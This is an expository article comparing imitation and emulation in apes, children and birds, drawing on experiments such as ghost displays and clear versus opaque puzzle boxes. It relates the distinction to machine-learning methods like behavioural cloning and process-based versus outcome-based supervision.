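# Imitating methods versus emulating outcomes in learning from demonstrations

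## What a learner can take from a demonstration

A learner who watches someone carry out a task can copy the demonstrator's actions, which psychologists call imitation, or pursue the same result by other means, which they call emulation. Research on the distinction took shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s in studies of apes and young children, many of which used boxes with a reward inside. Engineers face a version of it when they train robots and language models on human demonstrations, because a machine can learn to reproduce a person's actions or learn what the person was trying to achieve. The distinction also applies to supervising AI systems, since an overseer (the person or system that judges a machine's work during training) can judge the machine's steps or its results.

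### Actions, results and goals

Suppose a woman opens a box that a child has never seen before. She twists a bolt with her left hand, pulls it out, lifts the lid and takes a peanut. The child has seen how she moved, including which hand she used. The child has also seen the bolt come out, the lid go up and the peanut come within reach, and may have inferred that the woman wanted the peanut. Call and Carpenter (2002), in *Three sources of information in social learning*, separated these into actions, results and goals.

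A demonstrator's results and goals usually coincide, and they differ most clearly when the demonstrator fails. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, describe a 1995 experiment in which Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying to pull a dumbbell apart and losing hold of the ends. The infants pulled it apart as often as infants who had watched an adult succeed, although they had never seen the result and would have failed too if they had copied the adult's actions exactly.

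Many of the field's older terms are combinations of the three elements. Carpenter and Call compare these terms to molecules and the elements to atoms, and they prefer to start with the atoms. In mimicry, the child takes only the woman's actions, twisting and tugging as she did without caring whether anything opens. In emulation, the child takes only the result, and might pry up the lid with a spoon. In goal emulation, the child takes only what the woman was trying to do, which is possible even after a failed demonstration. Carpenter and Call use "imitative learning" for cases where the child takes all three, doing what the woman did in order to get what she was after. Their scheme also covers less familiar combinations, such as Heyes and Ray's "outcome-sensitive imitation", which combines actions and results without the goal, and Want and Harris's "blind imitation", which combines actions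 and the goal without the result.

Most researchers now use "imitation" to mean copying the form of a movement, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In its example, a father picks up a block with his fingers curled around it. If his daughter then picks one up with her fingertips, she has probably not imitated him, although she also ends up holding a block. How closely the movements must match depends partly on how researchers score them. Carpenter and Call point out that "action" can mean a general movement, a style of movement, or the exact position of the fingers, and a learner may copy an action at one level but not at another.

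Copying a movement also requires a learner to match movements they see to movements they feel, which psychologists call the correspondence problem. A learner copying a frown, for example, has to produce it with a face they cannot see. Emulation avoids this problem because the learner copies only the result. In an example from OECS, a learner can reproduce what someone did to a potato with a fork by pushing things around until one plate looks like the other, regardless of how the demonstrator held the fork.

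In 2003 Call and Carpenter added a fourth element, context, because it changes what the other three mean. A lid may stick, so the right actions for the right goal still leave the box shut. If the food at the end of a rake is rotten, an onlooker may conclude that the person holding the rake wants something else. Learners also shift their attention from one element to another between tasks, and even between attempts at the same task, so it is risky to label a species as imitators or emulators based on tests with one apparatus.

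### How emulation got its name

In 1896 Conwy Lloyd Morgan, an early student of animal behaviour, distinguished reproducing another's actions from reproducing the results of those actions, and noted that people commonly called both imitation. The term emulation came from child psychology in the late 1980s, when David Wood used it for children who reach the same end as a demonstrator by means they have never observed. Michael Tomasello adopted the term in 1990 to explain an ape experiment that he and his colleagues had already published.

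Tomasello, Davis-DaSilva and colleagues (1987), in *Observational learning of tool-use by young chimpanzees*, gave chimpanzees a T-shaped bar and some food that they could reach only with the bar. Some watched an adult use the bar to get the food, while others saw the adult but no demonstration. The older chimpanzees, aged eight and nine, did not learn to use the tool in either case. Among those aged four to six, the ones that had watched the demonstration learned far more readily than the ones that had not, but none of them copied the demonstrator's precise two-step technique. They had therefore learned something other than the method from watching, and Tomasello's explanation was that they had learned what the bar could do.

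The experiment fits Wood's definition less well than one might expect. When the food was in the awkward position that called for the two-step technique, the young chimpanzees failed to get it. They had learned that the bar rakes in food, but they did not find a new way to reach the demonstrator's result, as the definition requires. Tomasello (2018), in *Great Apes and Human Development*, summarized the studies that followed as showing that "chimpanzees emulated and human children imitated", but added that later work had required softening the claim somewhat. Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues, in *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, object more strongly, citing experiments in which chimpanzees copied local traditions from one another.

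As more laboratories used the word "emulation", it came to cover several kinds of learning. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* describes four kinds distinguished by the psychologists Huang and Charman. In end-state emulation, seeing the open box is enough to prompt the learner to open it, regardless of how the demonstrator did so. In goal emulation, the learner attributes an aim to the demonstrator and devises a strategy to achieve it. Object movement re-enactment is closer to copying, because the learner makes the bolt move as it moved before. In emulation through affordance learning, the learner sees from the moving parts what can be done with them, for instance that the bolt slides and that the lid is free once the bolt is gone. Affordances are the uses an object offers to whoever handles it, and knowing them can help with other boxes too.

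The cockatoo study tested the different predictions these varieties make. Some birds saw a trained bird rake in food with a tool. Others saw a ghost display, in which the tool moved without anyone visibly moving it, and others saw food travel into a bird's reach by itself. If the birds learned from the movement of objects or from affordances, the ghost display should have worked about as well as the live demonstration. If seeing the end state were enough, watching the food travel should have worked about as well too. The results matched neither prediction. The researchers found most of the results compatible with birds reproducing the outcome a demonstrator produced, which need not involve any idea of the demonstrator's goal.

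Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, came closer to emulation in Wood's sense. They put a peanut out of reach at the bottom of a narrow upright tube, so that a chimpanzee had to add water until the peanut floated up. In an earlier study, only 7 of 44 chimpanzees had worked this out alone. Some animals now watched another chimpanzee spit water into the tube, while others watched a human pour water from a bottle. The second group had no bottle and had seen no spitting, so they could not have solved the task by imitation. Both demonstrations raised the number of successes, and the researchers found no difference between them.

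### Interest in the object alone

A learner can also benefit from a demonstration without learning any of this from it. Watching the woman handle the bolt may simply make the child interested in it. The child then goes to it sooner, fiddles with it longer and discovers by trial and error that it comes out. Psychologists call this stimulus enhancement when the interest attaches to an object or cue, and local enhancement when it attaches to a place. *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) notes that both are well documented in birds, which gather where a member of the flock has found food.

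Observers can mistake enhancement for imitation or emulation. The child who watched opens the box faster than a child who did not, and may even twist the bolt, because twisting is a natural thing to do to a bolt. Faster success therefore shows only that the demonstration helped. The 1987 experiment by Tomasello and colleagues partly guarded against this mistake. Chimpanzees handled the T-bar whether or not they had seen a demonstration, but only those that had seen it in use used it as a tool, so a difference in interest could not explain the whole effect. To show that a learner copied a *method*, an experimenter needs to compare learners who saw the same object used to the same end in different ways.

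### Four training targets for a machine

Machine learning has counterparts to these strategies. A machine learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The target that shapes the policy can come from a demonstration. It can also come from an overseer who evaluates what the machine itself has done, an option the child at the box did not have. Either kind of target can concern steps or results.

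| Source of the target | Target concerns steps | Target concerns results |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | Behavioural cloning: the machine learns to predict and reproduce the demonstrator's actions. | Inverse reinforcement learning: the machine infers from behaviour the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue. |
| An overseer's evaluation | Process-based supervision: the machine learns from judgements of its own steps. | Outcome-based supervision: the machine learns from whether its final result scores well. |

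*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the top row as a difference between asking how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to recorded pairs of situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function, which scores how desirable each move is, and a machine can then search for a policy that scores well.

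The parallel with psychology is useful but loose. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) applies Call and Carpenter's scheme to machines, treating mimicry as copying a trajectory and emulation as replicating goals. Call and Carpenter's own term for replicating goals is goal emulation, and inverse reinforcement learning is closest to that. But a reward function can assign value to particular moves as well as end states, so a machine watching the woman at the box might infer that she wanted the peanut, or that she liked using her left hand.

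In the bottom row, the difference is what the overseer scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an outcome reward as depending only on whether a checker accepts the final answer, and a process reward as the sum of scores for the intermediate steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that under outcome supervision the training data may still contain every step, but without labels marking each one as valid or not.

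Copying a person's steps is different from being graded on one's own. In long division, for example, a machine trained by behavioural cloning receives worked solutions and learns to write the line that a person would write next, so it tends to pick up the person's habits, including detours and slips. Under process-based supervision, the machine writes its own working and an overseer marks each line. This trains the machine towards whatever the overseer accepts, so a line that no person has ever written can earn full credit, as can a wrong line if the overseer misses the error.

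Published work often blurs the difference between copying reasoning steps and grading them. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, discusses datasets of written reasoning under process supervision and says that they can be used either for behavioural cloning or for optimisation against a reward. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organisation that favours supervising process, describes a process-based business adviser that would "imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight", which combines copying with a supervisor's approval. Yet Ought's definition of process-based systems refers to direct supervision of reasoning steps and does not mention copying. The distinction affects how evidence applies, because an experiment on children who copy needless steps bears directly on cloning and only indirectly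 on grading.

All of these strategies become harder to judge when the learner's situation differs from the demonstrator's. If the bolt on the child's box is on the other side, the woman's exact movements will miss it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis see an advantage for inverse reinforcement learning here, because an inferred aim can still guide a machine when the task or environment has changed too much for direct copying. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine robot models at four levels of increasing difference from the demonstration. In its example, a person steeps a tea bag, and the robot then faces the same scene, a tea bag in another place, loose leaves, or only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep. Performance held steady through the first three levels and collapsed at the last, where the same purpose required a different method. The models were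 policies that map observations to actions, so the test shows where such policies fail, but not that an inferred reward would have done better.

Emulation can also fail in a new setting. Carpenter and Call report that children who see a result without the actions behind it often have trouble reproducing it. Improvising can also be dangerous. Many cultures in Africa and South America make cassava safe to eat through a long sequence of cutting, soaking and drying that removes its cyanide, and OECS notes that they have little insight into how the procedure works. A cook who tried to get the same result with a shorter method could poison the household.

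## Tests that separate copied actions from copied results

Experimenters have two main ways to test whether a learner copied a method or only its result. They can show different learners different methods of getting the same result, or they can show only the actions or only the result.

### One result, two methods

A two-action test uses a task that can be done in two ways, such as removing a bolt from a box by either twisting and pulling it or poking it through from the other side. Half the children watch an adult twist the bolt, and half watch the same adult poke it. The box, the reward and the number of demonstrations stay the same. Both groups have watched someone handle the bolt, so a difference in interest cannot explain a difference in method. Imitators should use the method they saw. Emulators only want the bolt out, so twisting should be equally common in both groups. A third group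 that sees no demonstration shows which method children prefer without one.

Dawson and Foss used this design in 1965 with budgerigars, which could take the lid off a food dish with the beak or the foot. In 1996 Andrew Whiten's group used it with chimpanzees and children, who were given an "artificial fruit". This was a box with fastenings that, like a husk, had to be removed to reach the food. According to Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, some chimpanzees watched a person twist a bolt before removing it, although twisting did not help free it. Some of these chimpanzees then twisted the bolt too, and Whiten's group concluded that they had copied an action.

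Tomasello objected that a chimpanzee watching a person twist a bolt could learn from the bolt's movement that it turns, and then twist it without copying the person's hand movements. Tennie and colleagues raise the same objection to a later experiment, in which a block kept food from coming down a chute. One chimpanzee demonstrator used a stick to lift the block, and another used it to push the block back through a hole. An observer who has learned only that the stick goes in the hole will make much the same movements as the demonstrator. Tennie and colleagues would call this a "two-actions/two-results task", because the experimenters varied both what the demonstrator did and what happened to the object.

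One remedy is to vary a part of the demonstration that has less effect on the object, such as which body part the demonstrator uses or the style of the movement. Tennie and colleagues credit studies of birds, dogs and marmosets with doing this, but they argue that most of the ape studies that found copying cannot show whether the apes copied an action or a result. *How do apes ape?*, by Whiten, Horner and colleagues, reviewed 31 experiments on social learning in great apes and concluded that apes do ape, at least in certain conditions, but many of those apes may have copied what the object did rather than what the demonstrator did.

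A two-action test can also hide copying that did take place. In *Experimental studies of traditions and underlying transmission processes in chimpanzees*, researchers introduced a lifting technique into one group of chimpanzees and a poking technique into another. Lifting spread only in the group where they had introduced it, which is good evidence of social learning. But poking appeared in the lifting group without a demonstrator and became the dominant technique in both groups, so a comparison made only at the end would have missed this evidence. A learner's first attempt is therefore more informative than later ones, because the learner has not yet had time to discover the alternative. The same caution applies to the two-action door that Horner and Whiten built into their puzzle boxes.

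### Actions without a result, and a result without actions

Call and colleagues took a demonstration apart using a plastic tube with a cap on each end. The tube opened if someone pulled off a cap or broke it in the middle. They tested 50 chimpanzees and 48 children aged about two and a half, and assigned each to one of four conditions:

- In the full demonstration, the learner watched someone open the tube.
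- In the action-only condition, the learner watched someone try and fail, because the experimenters had secretly glued the tube.
- In the end-state condition, the learner found two tubes lying open and saw nobody open them.
- In the baseline condition, the learner simply received a tube.

Learners who copy actions should benefit from the two conditions that show actions, and learners who copy results should benefit from the two that show an open tube. In each of the first three conditions, half the learners saw the caps method or its result and half saw the middle method or its result, so the researchers could also check whether learners opened the tube at the place they had been shown.

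The chimpanzees opened the tube about equally often in all four conditions, and most managed it without a demonstration. What they had seen did affect where they opened it. Those that had found an open tube tended to open theirs in the same place, while those that had watched a failed attempt tended to try the other place. The demonstrator's technique made little difference. Only two of the ten chimpanzees that opened the tube after a full demonstration used the demonstrator's action, as did one of eight after a failed attempt. To estimate how often actions would match by chance, the researchers paired the actions of chimpanzees that had watched nobody with the demonstrators' actions in 100 random arrangements. The typical match rate was about as high as the rate after demonstrations.

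The children's results were nearly the reverse. They opened the tube more often if they had seen an adult's actions, whether or not the adult had succeeded, and finding an open tube did not help them. The adult deliberately used an odd style, twisting the cap with large wrist movements or bending the tube by pushing its middle up with her thumbs, although a child could have pulled the cap off. Among the children who twisted or bent the tube, all nine who had seen the adult twist it did the same, as did five of the six who had seen her bend it.

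Call and colleagues report that 93 per cent of children copied the action they saw, but that figure leaves out seven children who did something else. With those seven included, 14 of 22 children, or 64 per cent, matched the demonstrator. Among children who had seen no actions, 33 per cent happened to make a matching movement, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The evidence that children copied the style is good, but weaker than the 93 per cent figure suggests. The evidence does answer Tomasello's objection about the bolt, because children also copied the twisting when glue held the cap still, so they could not have learned it by watching the cap turn.

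The comparison between the species is uneven. The children watched an adult repeat one failed action five times with grunts of frustration, while the chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee that often tried something else when its usual method failed. The apes averaged eleven and a half years old and the oldest was 40, so the study compared mostly grown or nearly grown apes with toddlers. Because the tube was easy for chimpanzees, a demonstration could do little to improve their success rate.

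The apes' behaviour after the demonstrator failed to open the tube also has two possible explanations. They may have understood what the demonstrator wanted and found another way to get it, which would be goal emulation, or they may have learned only that the tube does not open where the demonstrator tried.

Failure after an end-state display is poor evidence that a learner prefers copying actions. A toddler who ignores an opened tube may want to open one but be unable to work out how from the end state alone.

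### Gestures that achieve nothing

The "do as I do" test uses no object. A trainer first teaches an animal to reproduce a set of familiar gestures on command, rewarding each match. The trainer then gives the same command with gestures the animal has not practised, such as touching an ear or clapping. These gestures do not move or open anything, so an emulator has no result to work towards. If someone who does not know which gesture the animal saw can identify it from the animal's response, the animal must have matched the body movement.

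Keith and Catherine Hayes reported the first test of this kind in 1952 with Viki, a chimpanzee they had raised at home. Custance, Whiten and Bard used the method again in 1995 with young chimpanzees. In both studies the animals reproduced some of the new gestures, so chimpanzees can solve the correspondence problem at least roughly. But these animals had been trained at length to copy, and their success does not show that an untrained chimpanzee would copy actions when it wants to get into a box.

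Tennie and colleagues cite a test in which untrained chimpanzees could have earned large rewards by copying another chimpanzee's begging gesture, but did not copy it. This fits the view that chimpanzees do not copy actions spontaneously, though an untrained animal may also fail because it has not worked out that copying brings the food.

### Objects that move by themselves

In a ghost display, experimenters move the objects inconspicuously, using for example the magnets under the table in the cockatoo study or the clear fishing line that held a hammer over a nut in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*. Emulators should learn as much from this as from a live demonstration. Imitators have nobody to copy, so they should do no better than learners who saw no demonstration.

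Lydia Hopper, Andrew Whiten and two colleagues published a comparison of this kind in 2008, with 40 chimpanzees and 40 children aged three to four. They used a box with a small front door that slid left or right with equal ease to uncover a grape, so this was also a two-action test. *An Evaluation of the Efficacy of Video Displays for Use With Chimpanzees* (Hopper, Lambeth and Schapiro, 2012) reports that eight of the chimpanzees watched a familiar chimpanzee push the door in one direction. All eight then opened it, and seven pushed it the same way on their first try. Random choices would produce seven or more matches about 4 per cent of the time. When the researchers later gave the box to 12 chimpanzees without a demonstration, only six opened it.

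The ghost display worked just as well for getting the door open. *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning* reports that in the earlier study, all eight chimpanzees and all eight children who watched the door slide by itself, with no companion present, went on to open it. None of the eight squirrel monkeys in the later study did. But according to Tennie and colleagues, the chimpanzees pushed the door in the direction it had moved only if another chimpanzee had been in the room during the display, and then only on the first trial. The University of St Andrews' 2008 announcement of the results, *Chimpanzees and children*, adds that chimpanzees kept to the direction they had seen over time only if a live group-mate had demonstrated it, whereas children did not need a live demonstrator.

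Chimpanzees can therefore learn something from results alone when the task is this simple, but on harder tasks they often learn nothing. In their earlier study, Hopper and colleagues also tried ghost displays of the lifting technique. Chimpanzees that could learn it from a live demonstrator did not learn it from watching the apparatus move by itself.

### Why ghost displays fail

Whiten and colleagues take these failures as evidence against describing chimpanzees as emulators. A ghost display shows the object movements that an emulator should learn from, so if chimpanzees cannot learn from it, they presumably need to see the actions.

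Tennie and colleagues point out that a ghost display removes social cues as well as actions. Nobody in it wants the food, so the learner has no goal to infer. Often no other animal is present, and company itself may encourage an ape to engage with a task. Live demonstrations can have a similar problem, since glass or mesh sometimes separates the two animals. If apes need any of these social cues to take an interest, they could fail after a ghost display even if they are emulators.

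The presence of group-mates does not seem to be enough for chimpanzees to learn from a ghost display. In *The importance of witnessed agency in chimpanzee social learning of tool use*, chimpanzees watched a ghost display of a tool task with their group-mates, and none solved it. The researchers then showed them a human doing the task, a video of a chimpanzee doing it, and finally a live chimpanzee. The human and video demonstrations led to only limited success, although both showed the actions. This is a problem for the view that apes fail after ghost displays simply because they cannot see anyone act. However, the stages came in a fixed order, so the chimpanzees had more experience with the task by the time they saw the live demonstrator.

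In *Observational learning of tool use in children*, which used a tool task previously given to chimpanzees, children in two ghost conditions succeeded less often than children who watched a person. A poor result after a ghost display therefore doesn't necessarily reflect something specific to apes.

*Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* tried to separate some of these ingredients. It tested 12 birds, all of which had failed to get a nut out of a box with a stick in a first trial alone. Six watched Figaro, a male that had invented tool use for himself, use the stick to get the nut. The other six saw two control displays, called ghost displays, in which first the stick moved by itself and later the nut moved to Figaro. All three males that had watched Figaro use the tool learned to get the nut, but the three females in that group and the six birds that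 saw the ghost displays did not.

The birds that succeeded after watching Figaro did not copy his method. He raked, adjusting the stick as the nut moved, while they kept the stick on the floor and flipped the nut out sideways. One of them slid the stick into place with his tongue. The researchers note that the new box's smooth floor and the wide gaps at the bottom of its grid made flipping easier than it would have been where Figaro first learned to use tools, but he continued to rake.

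This is good evidence against close imitation, but the evidence for social learning comes from few birds. If three of the 12 would have succeeded whatever they saw, there was about a one in eleven chance that all three would be in the group that watched Figaro. The researchers found a statistically significant difference in how often the two groups picked up the sticks, though that could reflect greater interest in sticks. The ghost displays also never showed a stick moving by itself to deliver food to a companion who wanted it, because Figaro was absent when the stick moved and there was no stick when he was present.

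Tennie and colleagues designed their floating peanut experiment to avoid this problem. Observers saw either a chimpanzee spit water into the tube or a human pour it from a bottle. In both conditions, a second chimpanzee shared the observer's cage and took the peanut when it floated up, so both provided company, closeness and a visible goal. An imitator should have done better after seeing the spitting. None of the chimpanzees had solved the task before, but five of 13 got the peanut after seeing the spitting and three of 14 after seeing the pouring.

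The comparison between the groups does not settle whether seeing the spitting helped. Success rates of 38 per cent and 21 per cent are compatible with no difference, but also with a real advantage that groups of this size could not detect. Because Tennie and colleagues restored all the social cues at once, they could not say which of them mattered. Seeing some water already in the tube is probably not enough, since an earlier study found that chimpanzees did no better with a partly filled tube than with a dry one.

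Other experiments suggest explanations that have little to do with actions or goals. In *Social Models Enhance Apes' Memory for Novel Events*, Howard, Wagner and colleagues (2017) showed two gorillas and five chimpanzees videos of events involving either a human hand or a mechanical substitute. They concluded that a social model helps apes remember an event. An ape that fails after a ghost display may therefore have understood the display but forgotten it.

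Rewarding the observer may also matter. In *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* (Ferrucci, Nougaret and Genovesio, 2019), a computer chose between pairs of objects on a screen while a rhesus monkey watched, and the monkey got a reward whenever the computer chose correctly. When the three monkeys then chose for themselves, they were right 63, 75 and 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In an earlier experiment with a different task, macaques saw and heard the computer's feedback but received no reward, and they learned nothing. But Ferrucci's monkeys only had to remember which object was rewarded, not work out a movement or technique. The cockatoos also got a piece of nut after each ghost display, and it did not help them use a stick.

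In *The Ghosts in the Computer* (Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford, 2011), four-year-olds had to touch three pictures in the right order after a computer had highlighted them one by one. Guessing succeeds about one time in six. Between 43 and 50 per cent of children who had already practised on the touchscreen with other pictures got the order right on their first try, compared with between 5 and 11 per cent of children who had not practised. Unpractised children did better when a person demonstrated, with 35 per cent correct in one version and 65 per cent in another.

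Subiaul and colleagues expected children to learn from the computer if they thought of it as an agent with goals. The children tended to see the computer as an agent, but those who did so more strongly were not reliably better at the task. The unpractised children failed even though they saw it as an agent too. Instead, already knowing how the screen worked helped children learn from a display with nobody in it.

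## The clear and opaque puzzle boxes

A learner who can see how a device works has less need to copy the person using it. If a child can see that a bolt holds a lid shut, she can ignore any of the demonstrator's actions that don't affect the bolt. If the mechanism is hidden, any step might matter, so copying all of them is safer. Psychologists call a task causally opaque when a learner cannot see or infer which steps produce the result. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested whether learners imitate when a task is opaque and emulate when it is not.

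Researchers had tended to find that chimpanzees imitate in studies with the artificial fruit, whose bolts are hard to make sense of, and emulate in studies with rakes, where they can watch the tool touch the food. Horner and Whiten suspected that opacity explained the difference. To test this, they needed one task whose workings they could either show or hide.

### One box in two versions

The two boxes had the same design, but one was clear and the other was opaque. Each was a cube about 20 centimetres across with two holes. A bolt covered the hole in the top, and a small door covered the hole in the front. Behind the door, a tube sloped down to a piece of food. The top hole was useless for getting the food because a barrier inside the box stopped any tool inserted there from reaching the tube.

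A human demonstrator struck the bolt three times with a metal rod, removed the bolt and pushed the rod into the top hole, where it hit the barrier. She then opened the door, pushed the rod into the front hole and pulled out the food. Her movements were the same with both boxes, but an onlooker could see the rod stop at the barrier only in the clear one. In both boxes the tube was black and the food was wrapped in black plastic, so an animal could not find the right hole just by looking for the food.

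The learners were 12 wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Each chimpanzee sat beside the demonstrator or on her lap, watched three demonstrations and then had up to five minutes with the box. The chimpanzee got two more tries, with one more demonstration before each. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated the procedure with the other box. Six chimpanzees started with the opaque box and six with the clear one.

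Horner and Whiten also built a two-action test into the boxes. The demonstrator could either push or drag the bolt out, and either lift or slide the door. Within each set of six chimpanzees, three saw her push the bolt and lift the door, and the other three saw her drag the bolt and slide the door, which made four groups of three. The method they saw made no detectable difference to how often they used the top hole, so the researchers combined the groups that had met the boxes in the same order.

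### What the chimpanzees did

The researchers measured copying of the useless step as the percentage of a learner's tool insertions that went into the top hole. The table gives the median for each group, including the children they tested later.

| Learners | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| 6 chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% (opaque) | 6% (clear) |
| 6 chimpanzees, clear box first | 0% (clear) | 8% (opaque) |
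| 8 children, opaque box first | 71% (opaque) | 80% (clear) |
| 8 children, clear box first | 75% (clear) | 80% (opaque) |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box made more than half of their insertions in the top hole, which was useless. When they moved to the clear box, the median share of insertions in that hole fell to 6 per cent. The test statistic for this change is the most extreme possible with six animals, so all six must have used the top hole less. Practice does not explain the fall, because the chimpanzees that started with the clear box hardly used the top hole either. The difference also appeared on the first try, before the animals could have learned by trial and error that the hole was useless.

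Horner and Whiten concluded that chimpanzees prefer to emulate when they can see which steps matter, and imitate when they cannot. They expected the same pattern in the wild. A young chimpanzee learning to fish for termites cannot see what the stick does inside the mound, so it may copy more closely than one learning to crack nuts, where every blow is visible.

This explanation assumes that the chimpanzees understood why the top hole was useless. They would have needed to know that a tool must touch food to move it, and that a transparent barrier prevents contact. Horner and Whiten tested the same 12 animals on both points over the following two weeks.

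In the first control test, each chimpanzee chose between two rakes, only one of which would touch the food when pulled. The median score over ten trials was 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the second, the chimpanzee chose between food it could reach with a rake and food behind a transparent panel. The median score over eight trials was 75 per cent. Scores did not improve during either test, so the chimpanzees probably did not learn the answers during the tests. The results show that most of these chimpanzees could have recognised that the top hole was useless, but not that they did so at the box.

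### From the clear box to the opaque one

The chimpanzees that started with the clear box matter most for the question of new settings. They had been able to see the barrier under the top hole before they were given the opaque box, where the demonstrator also used the top hole, five times in all. Their median use of the top hole rose only from 0 to 8 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for chimpanzees that had started with the opaque box. We would have expected a larger rise if chimpanzees copied whenever the mechanism was out of sight.

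Horner and Whiten suggest that the animals applied what they had learned from the clear box to the opaque one. If so, an emulator does not need to see the mechanism when it acts, provided it has already learned which steps matter. A learner that has only seen opaque boxes does not know this and will tend to repeat the useless step on the next one.

The evidence for this carry-over is weaker than the evidence that chimpanzees changed their behaviour when they moved from the opaque box to the clear one. Horner and Whiten infer the carry-over from the lack of a statistically significant rise in use of the top hole when the clear-first group moved to the opaque box. But only three of the six animals changed at all, and all three used the top hole more. A test based on three animals cannot reach significance however large the change. Comparing the two groups' behaviour with the opaque box is more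 informative. The gap is large, 59 per cent against 8 per cent, but the researchers do not report a direct test of it.

Habit could also explain the result. Most of the chimpanzees got food out of the boxes, so those that started with the clear box may simply have kept doing what had just worked. They could have done that without knowing what lay under the top hole. An experimenter could separate habit from causal knowledge by letting chimpanzees watch demonstrations with the clear box but handle only the opaque one.

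Whichever explanation is right, ignoring the top hole worked because the two boxes were identical inside. If the opaque box had needed a push through the top hole to release the food, the chimpanzees that had learned from the clear box would have been the most likely to skip that step.

### Children with the same boxes

Horner and Whiten then gave the boxes to 16 children aged three to five at nurseries in Scotland, with a sticker as the reward. In a pilot study, other children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main experiment, she told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room. A hidden camera recorded what happened.

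The children used the top hole for most of their insertions with both boxes, regardless of which box came first. Seeing the barrier made no detectable difference. In both groups, median use of the top hole was slightly higher with the second box than with the first, so the children showed no sign of dropping the useless step with practice. They also almost always copied the demonstrator's way of removing the bolt and opening the door.

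Psychologists call this overimitation: copying steps that visibly contribute nothing to the goal. By this definition, only the clear box tests for it, because a chimpanzee that uses the top hole of an opaque box may be making a sensible guess about a mechanism it cannot see. The children's behaviour is harder to explain, since children of this age can usually tell which parts of an apparatus matter. Researchers disagree about whether they misjudge the mechanism or copy for social reasons.

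The comparison between the species was uneven in two ways. The children used the box alone, while the experimenter stayed with the chimpanzees. This should, if anything, have made the children less inclined to copy. But only the children watched a demonstrator of their own species. Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, cite a review of 23 studies which concluded that the use of human demonstrators did not seem to explain the differences found between chimpanzees and people.

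Sixteen children from two Scottish nurseries are also a narrow sample of humans. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, argue that psychologists have relied too heavily on Western children when distinguishing sharply between apes and humans. Clay and Tennie note, however, that researchers have found overimitation in non-Western cultures too.

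### Where to act or how to act

In *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes* (2010), Tennie, Greve and colleagues doubt that Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees imitated at all. Chimpanzees put sticks into holes without being shown how, so a chimpanzee watching the demonstration needs to learn only which holes to try. On this view, the chimpanzees with the opaque box copied *where* the demonstrator acted, not *how* she acted.

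Research on other tasks makes this plausible. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) reviews studies of apes that people had raised or trained, which are probably the best imitators among apes. Even these apes were generally poor at copying new actions, though they were good at copying familiar ones. Subiaul also notes that apes habitually use sticks to get at rewards, both in captivity and in the wild.

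How the chimpanzees handled the bolt supports the objection, because they reached the same hole as the demonstrator without reliably copying the demonstrated method. Most discovered that they could slip the rod through a small gap behind the bolt, so they did not need to remove it. Five removed it, but they did not consistently use the method they had seen. The chimpanzees also handled the middle of the bolt as often as either end, although the demonstrator had worked only on the ends.

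The door gives better evidence that the chimpanzees copied a method. Those that had seen the demonstrator lift the door lifted it a median of 96 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those that had seen her slide it. An independent coder correctly identified which method each of six randomly chosen animals had seen. But Clay and Tennie point out that this could be object movement re-enactment, an objection similar to Tomasello's about the twisted bolt.

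Later results also suggest that chimpanzees copy this kind of method less readily than children do. Tennie and colleagues gave 36 apes, most of them chimpanzees, and 74 two-year-old children puzzle boxes that each opened in two ways. The children copied what they had seen on their first try. The researchers found some copying among the apes only when they averaged the apes' performance over several tries.

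A more basic problem is that all four of Horner and Whiten's groups watched demonstrations, so there is no baseline for how often chimpanzees would use the top hole unprompted. A chimpanzee with a rod and an opaque box might well try both holes. If it tried them equally often, half of its insertions would go into the top one, not far from the 59 per cent the researchers observed. With the clear box, the same animal could see the barrier and leave the top hole alone. Exploration could therefore produce much the same pattern even if the chimpanzees did not copy the useless step, but it would not explain why they matched the demonstrator's way of opening the door.

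The experiment is therefore good evidence that chimpanzees use what they can see of a mechanism, even though only six animals received the boxes in each order. It is weaker evidence that they copy actions when the mechanism is hidden.

### Bonobos and orangutans

In an earlier experiment from 1995, Call and Tomasello showed orangutans how to get food out of an opaque box by moving a lever. The orangutans could not see what the lever did inside, so they could learn from the demonstration only by imitating it, and they failed. Horner and Whiten suspect that the lever movements were too small or too similar for the orangutans to tell apart. Still, the result shows that hiding the mechanism is not always enough to make an ape imitate.

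Clay and Tennie designed a test to avoid the problem with sticks. They used small wooden boxes and gestures that moved nothing. The "do as I do" test also used such gestures, but the apes in this test had not been trained to copy. In one version, the demonstrator rubbed the box with the back of her hand and then rotated her wrist in the air beside it. In the other, she drew a cross on the lid with her finger and traced the groove around the box. In both versions, she then opened the box and gave the learner the reward inside.

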